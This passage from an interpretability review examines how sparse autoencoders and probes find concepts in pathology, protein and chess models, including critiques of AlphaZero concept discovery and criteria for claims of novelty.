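Researchers are still working to reduce scanner bias. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrains pathology models, and *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) corrects a model's activations afterwards, using different regions of a slide. A benchmark based on known biology would not detect this bias. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), for example, grades a model by whether it has a sparse feature that follows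 a cell's identity, but a model with such a feature could also have hundreds that follow the scanner.

Artefacts in other fields can also pass for expert concepts. The probe that seemed to detect crystal symmetry in UMA-S relied on how the database orients the crystals, which no list of materials properties includes. Gene-activity data often contain batch effects, which are technical differences between cells processed in different laboratories or on different days. If one laboratory's handling stresses its cells, a feature that detects that laboratory's samples would have stress genes at the top of its list, and an enrichment test would label it "stress response". The label would describe the biology correctly but hide that the feature identifies the laboratory.

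Auditors can reduce this risk by scoring every feature against the dataset's own records (laboratory, date, instrument and source database) as well as the expert terms. A feature that matches "stress response" at 0.6 but one laboratory at 0.9 would then stand out. This works only for details that someone recorded.

### The case for starting from known concepts

The strongest reply to the charge of bias is that the vocabulary usually has no effect on what the autoencoder learns. Simon and Zou's dictionaries contain thousands of features that match no Swiss-Prot term, and anyone can examine them. An auditor can also see from a low labelled share how much remains unexplained. *ConceptScope* (2025) characterises bias in image datasets using autoencoders that learn visual concepts without manual labels. By this argument, the bias lies in how researchers use and report the features, which is much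 easier to correct than a biased dictionary.

A known vocabulary also makes exceptions visible. Simon and Zou noticed the missing Nudix label only because the feature's other top proteins all had it. Beattie and colleagues found a similar error in a study of *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved almost identical wings. One feature responded to the shape of the rays on the hindwing, which differs between two lookalike subspecies. Among the images labelled as one species, the one that activated the feature most turned out to be a mislabelled specimen of the other.

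Free-form descriptions would not remove the bias toward known concepts, since the person or language model writing them also draws on familiar ideas. Expert terms at least have fixed definitions, so other researchers can repeat the comparison and find mistakes.

These are good reasons to keep using expert vocabularies, but they do not justify using the same terms to choose the dictionary, because doing so affects which unlabelled features exist. They also do not apply to ProtSAE's named features, which cannot differ from the database as freely. An exception is visible only if the feature already matches some term, so unlabelled features do not offer this advantage.

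### Hiding part of the vocabulary

Researchers could measure the bias by hiding a random fifth of the vocabulary and repeating every step that uses it, including the choice of dictionary. They would then restore the hidden terms, find the features that match them, and check how they had treated those features in the audit.

With 433 terms, about 87 would be hidden. If a third of them have a matching feature, as in the best layer of the smallest ESM-2, the results might look like this (the counts are invented):

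| What happened to the hidden concept | Terms |
|---|---|
| Flagged: the audit reported its feature as a consistent pattern without a name | 8 |
| Mislabelled: its feature received one of the remaining terms | 12 |
| Ignored: its feature got no label and no further attention | 9 |
| No matching feature, even with the full vocabulary | 58 |

The audit flagged 8 of the 29 concepts it could have found, or 28%. Whether that is good depends on how many features it flagged altogether. If it flagged 400 of 8,000 unlabelled features, eight would be far better than chance, because a random 400 would include about one of the 17 unlabelled features that represent hidden concepts. If it flagged 4,000, eight would be no better than chance.

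Researchers should hide related terms together, because a feature for "RING-type zinc finger" would otherwise get the label "zinc finger". They should also take care when using language models, which can supply the term "zinc finger" even if it is missing from the list. The result would be an optimistic estimate, because known concepts tend to be common and distinct enough for people to have noticed them and are probably easier to find than unknown ones.

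Features can be mislabelled even when no one hides a term from the vocabulary. Two of Simon and Zou's features respond to beta barrels in general but received the label for one particular kind.

No published study appears to have run the full test. Beattie and colleagues come closest, with an experiment they call controlled rediscovery. They trained an autoencoder on about 56,000 images of fish without labels for body parts, then looked for ten annotated parts among its features. Seven of the ten had a feature that matched reasonably well, and parts that covered more of the images were easier to recover. Because they used the labels to find the best feature for each part, the experiment tests whether the autoencoder learned features for the parts, not whether an auditor without the labels would have noticed them.

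Their butterfly experiment is closer to an audit. For three pairs of lookalike subspecies, they ranked features by how well each one separated the pair:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of each subspecies, and $U$ counts the pairs of images, one from each subspecies, in which the feature is stronger for the first subspecies. A score of 0 means the feature does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two subspecies perfectly. The ranking used the names of the subspecies but no list of wing traits. An expert on the team then examined the top five features for each pair of subspecies, and three to five of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart.

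These traits would count as flagged. The experiment does not show how many other known traits the ranking missed, and the expert knew what to look for. The experiment also began with a specific question, what distinguishes two subspecies, and auditors often don't have one. Beattie and colleagues leave finding something previously unknown to future work.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) hides images instead of terms. It trains autoencoders without any pictures of tench, a kind of fish, then adds those pictures back when matching features to concepts. Leaving them out of training had little effect on how well features matched concepts overall. The paper suggests that a concept that matches worse than others may be new. But measuring how well tench matches requires pictures labelled as tench, so the method could not flag a concept that nobody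 has labelled.

A partial test would be possible with existing work, because Simon and Zou did not use 298 of the terms when choosing their dictionaries. Ranking the twenty candidate dictionaries for each layer by their scores on those terms would show whether the dictionary that best fits the common terms also fits the others. If the two rankings differed widely, the selection would be favoring the concepts it was based on.

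## How can concepts outside the vocabulary be found and checked?

To find chess concepts that nobody has named, researchers have used AlphaZero's own choices instead of a list of terms. If AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, its activations should differ between the two, and the difference may reflect a concept that players don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap: through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts this way and taught some of them to four grandmasters, who then found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. But the grandmasters may just have learned to look for unusual moves, and the researchers describe no control group that could rule this out.

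### Comparing the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected

McGrath and colleagues could probe AlphaZero only for the concepts on their list. Schut and colleagues started instead with positions that AlphaZero learned to handle late in its training. They compared two versions of AlphaZero whose Elo ratings differed by 75 points, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves.

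AlphaZero then searched each position, exploring possible continuations move by move. The researchers recorded the line it preferred and some weaker lines from the same search. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them could be arbitrary. For the rest, they looked for a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$, a list of weights for the numbers in one layer, by solving

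$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ is the layer's activation after move $t$ of the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point of a weaker line. The weighted sum $\mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{z}$ measures how strongly the concept is present, so the inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong at each point of the preferred line as at the same point of the weaker one. Minimising $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ keeps most weights at zero. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. Weaker lines can also branch off after the first or second move, and each adds more inequalities.

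A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities, so a working version also has to require a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose a layer has only three numbers, (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) in the weaker one, and the gap must be at least 1. The weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1/3) both satisfy this. The method picks the second set because its weights are smaller, although nothing in the chess position favors it.

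A vector in layer 19 has 16,384 weights, and one position gives perhaps 50 inequalities, so some vector will almost always satisfy them all, even if the lines differ for many unrelated reasons. Finding a vector that fits one position is therefore no evidence of a concept. The vector also has to separate AlphaZero's preferred line from a weaker one at every move in other positions. Schut and colleagues call the positions where it does this prototypes, and they used them as puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

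### Can another network learn the concept?

A concept should be useful to someone who learns it, so the researchers tested each one on a student network. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two chose the same move on the rest.

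Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so a control group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved significantly less than students trained on a concept's prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. This teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

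The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than those trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be better teaching material whatever concept they illustrate. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would show how much of the gain is specific to the concept.

The student was also a weak player. In the published examples, it had trained for 16,000 iterations. At that stage in the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, AlphaZero was only beginning to value material. If the two runs are comparable, some of the student's improvement could come from learning basic chess skills. A student close to the final version's strength would provide a harder test of an advanced concept.

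### Is the concept missing from human games?

A network can learn a useful concept that every grandmaster already knows. To exclude these, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, running positions from both through AlphaZero's network. They first counted the independent directions (the rank) that the activations span in several layers, using 17,184 positions:

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
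|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, so the researchers searched for new concepts in these two layers. The rank of the input is no higher for AlphaZero's games, which the researchers cite as evidence that the extra directions don't simply come from more varied positions. This only partly rules out that explanation, because the input mainly records which piece is on which square. Two collections can therefore have nearly the same rank even if one has far more unusual combinations of pieces. Comparing two separate sets of human games would show how much the rank varies for reasons unrelated to new concepts.

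The low accuracy that Lomasov and colleagues found for known themes in another network's deep layers is not evidence of new concepts either.

Schut and colleagues then gave each concept a novelty score. They took the $k$ main directions from each set of games and measured how closely a weighted sum of them could reproduce the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty} = E_{\text{human}}(k) - E_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

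$E$ is the error that remains after the best reconstruction. If the human directions leave an error of 0.40 and AlphaZero's leave 0.35, the score is 0.05. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions left a smaller error at every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

The test sets no minimum score, so a concept can pass with a tiny advantage at every $k$. It also favors AlphaZero's games, because the researchers derived the vectors from AlphaZero's play. Applying the same score to familiar concepts, with vectors derived from the same games, would show how often a known idea passes as new. The test also measures how grandmasters play rather than what they know, so an idea they understand but rarely get to use could look new.

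### Four grandmasters before and after

The grandmasters all held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts that the others were not given, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which one a puzzle illustrated.

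| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. With either count, all four grandmasters improved, and the overall share of correct answers nearly doubled.

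Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is consistent with 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts, but the standard error is too small to fit the counts. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Because the changes are whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, although each grandmaster worked on several. A sign test, which uses only the eight rises and two falls, gives a *p*-value of about 0.11.

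The main problem is that the grandmasters may have learned to distrust their first idea rather than learned the concepts. The puzzles came from positions where even a strong version of AlphaZero would choose a different move, so the natural move was probably often wrong, and a player might notice this after seeing a dozen solutions. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of priming could explain part of the gain, but they argue that top players are less susceptible because they already look for non-obvious moves.

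Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no control. Adding one would not require more grandmasters, because each could take the before-and-after tests on six concepts but study only three. Scores that rose mainly on the three studied concepts would be much better evidence for the concepts, while an equal rise on all six would mean the players had learned a general habit. The researchers cannot share AlphaZero's code or games, but they published the puzzles, so others could run this experiment with strong players.

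### What the concepts look like

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 in total. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

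In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's king. The grandmaster assigned this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards, and described the pawn advance as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues write that these plans combine known ideas in surprising ways, and admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They argue that a new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will resemble something familiar. That is reasonable, but it leaves other people with no definition to dispute. Researchers could test an unnamed concept by mixing puzzles from two concepts and asking grandmasters to sort them. If players who have studied the examples can't sort new puzzles better than chance, they probably haven't learned the concept, though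 they may have learned something useful.

The researchers also built a graph that links the discovered concepts to known ones. The concept in these two puzzles is linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, so it could be a mixture of familiar concepts. One way to check would be to predict its strength in each position from the 209 concepts that McGrath and colleagues used. An accurate prediction would be strong evidence that the concept isn't new. A poor prediction would be harder to interpret, because random directions are also hard to predict from known concepts.

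### Contrastive autoencoders for chess plans

Deriving one vector from one position gives many candidates that apply nowhere else. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, instead trained a single dictionary on many pairs of lines from Leela Chess Zero. Each input combines the network's activation at the starting position with its activation later in one of the two lines. The dictionary has common features $\mathbf{c}$, intended to describe what the lines share, and differentiating features $\mathbf{d}$, intended to describe how they differ. Besides the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, training minimises

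$$\lVert \mathbf{c}^{+} - \mathbf{c}^{-} \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{d}^{+} \odot \mathbf{d}^{-} \rVert_1$$

where + marks the better line, − marks the weaker one, and $\odot$ multiplies the two strengths of each feature. The left-hand part is zero if the common features are identical in both lines. The right-hand part is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. Poupart also trained a linear classifier on the differentiating features to tell which line they came from, which pushes them further apart.

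The separation was weak. On unseen positions, the classifier's F1 score was 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, although according to the paper's text the common features did better. Random guessing would score 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. Many features also had obvious defects. More than a hundred differentiating features were active on over 10% of the inputs, and some common features had apparently memorised particular lines.

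To make the dictionary easier to explore, Poupart grouped the features by where they are active, then repeatedly merged similar groups to form a tree. A person can inspect a large branch for a broad theme or a small one for a narrower pattern. But many of the features were outliers, and features in the same group did not have similar directions in the network. The branches also have no names, so someone still has to look at the positions in each branch to name it.

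Poupart claims to have discovered new strategic concepts. But the paper's two main examples, both picked by hand, appear to concern the protection of pieces and threats by a rook, and chess players already have names for both. The method organises candidate concepts but doesn't test whether any of them is new. Teaching the differentiating features to a student network, as Schut and colleagues did with their vectors, would at least show which ones help a player.

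### Are autoencoders better at finding concepts than at using them?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods work better with known ones. They distinguish tasks where the researcher specifies the concept at the start, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks where the concept is the result, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

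Two studies of language models tested autoencoders on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that several simple methods detected them better than an autoencoder. Prompting and further training also worked better than amplifying a feature for making a model write about a chosen concept.

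Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the information lost when an autoencoder reconstructs an activation. A classifier that already has labels is therefore better off using the original activation. But researchers have to choose what a classifier looks for, whereas an autoencoder gives them a list of candidates to search.

In their main example of discovery, Movva and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines and selected the features that best predicted how much attention a headline got. A language model then described these features, and each description became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model for hypotheses directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

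This method can work even if a feature is unreliable. For example, a feature for headlines about protests might miss half of them but still lead a researcher to suspect that protests attract readers. The researcher can then label the headlines by topic and test the idea without using the feature.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" broadly, though, to mean that the researcher could not have specified the answer in advance, even if the concept itself is familiar. Protests and rhyming, the concepts in their two main examples, are both familiar. In the rhyming example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that a language model writing a couplet had a feature for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, which ended in that word. They confirmed by intervening in the model that it had planned the rhyme. This was a discovery about how the model uses familiar concepts. Such evidence supports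 using autoencoders to find out which known concepts matter, but gives less support for using them to find concepts like AlphaZero's, which people struggle to put into words.

Lost information also limits discovery, because nobody can find a concept that the dictionary omits. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders mostly missed rare features, and an unknown concept may well be rare.

Peng and colleagues consider two objections to their view that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. The first is that the most important problems involve known concepts, such as controlling what a language model writes, so an advantage in discovery matters less. They answer that many open questions in auditing, medicine and social science require discovery. The second is that the division is too sharp, because some recent work uses autoencoders successfully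 with known concepts. They accept this and say they do not mean to rule out such uses. Their evidence for the advantage in discovery is fairly thin, since it rests mainly on two studies, and some of the same researchers ran the more prominent one.

### What a claim of novelty needs

The claim that a network has learned a new concept needs different evidence from the claim that the concept is new and true of the world. Evidence for the first claim should include stability across training runs. For AlphaZero, researchers could use half of a concept's puzzles to find a vector for it in an independently trained network, then check whether that vector separates good lines from weaker ones in the other half. It isn't enough for both networks to choose the same moves, since they might do so only because the moves are good. Researchers also need to show that the concept has an effect inside the network,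 for example that weakening it changes which line the network chooses.

To support a claim about the world, researchers should search for a matching term in every relevant vocabulary, in combinations of terms, and in the dataset's own records. An expert should then be able to use the concept to do something that was not possible before, such as solve a puzzle or predict which mutation will disable an enzyme. Finally, the claim needs confirmation from something that played no part in finding the feature. A different engine could check AlphaZero's solutions for a chess concept, while a claim about a protein would usually need a laboratory experiment.

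In biology, proposed concepts have been checked to different degrees. Peng and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues' protein features that predict properties such as heat stability, and describe the result as hypotheses about how structure affects function. Simon and Zou's proposed binding sites in glycosyltransferases have not yet been validated either. Setlur and colleagues went further by testing features on unfamiliar proteins, but they confirmed only where some features are active, not what the protein shapes there do. In pathology, Witte and colleagues suspected that certain features track how an image was made, and their results on images from other protocols support this.

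In this table, a dash means that the work described here gives no result.

| Case | Stable after retraining | No match with known concepts | Effect inside the model | Useful to an expert | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's concepts | – | Partly: closer to AlphaZero's games than to human ones | – | Probably, but no control group | – |
| Leela's contrastive features | – | No: the main examples have familiar names | – | – | – |
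| Planning a rhyme | – | No: familiar concepts in an unexpected role | Yes | – | – |
| Glycosyltransferase feature | – | No Swiss-Prot match, but a familiar enzyme family | – | Suggests binding sites | Not yet |
| Image-protocol features in pathology | – | Outside pathology terms, but a familiar kind of artefact | Yes, on a classifier trained on the features | Yes, for better predictions | Partly: images from other protocols |

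The importance of each criterion depends on the purpose. If a laboratory confirmed the proposed binding sites, they would be real even if no other autoencoder found the feature. An auditor studying how a particular model works needs stability and an effect inside the model more than novelty, because a familiar concept can also cause a model to fail.
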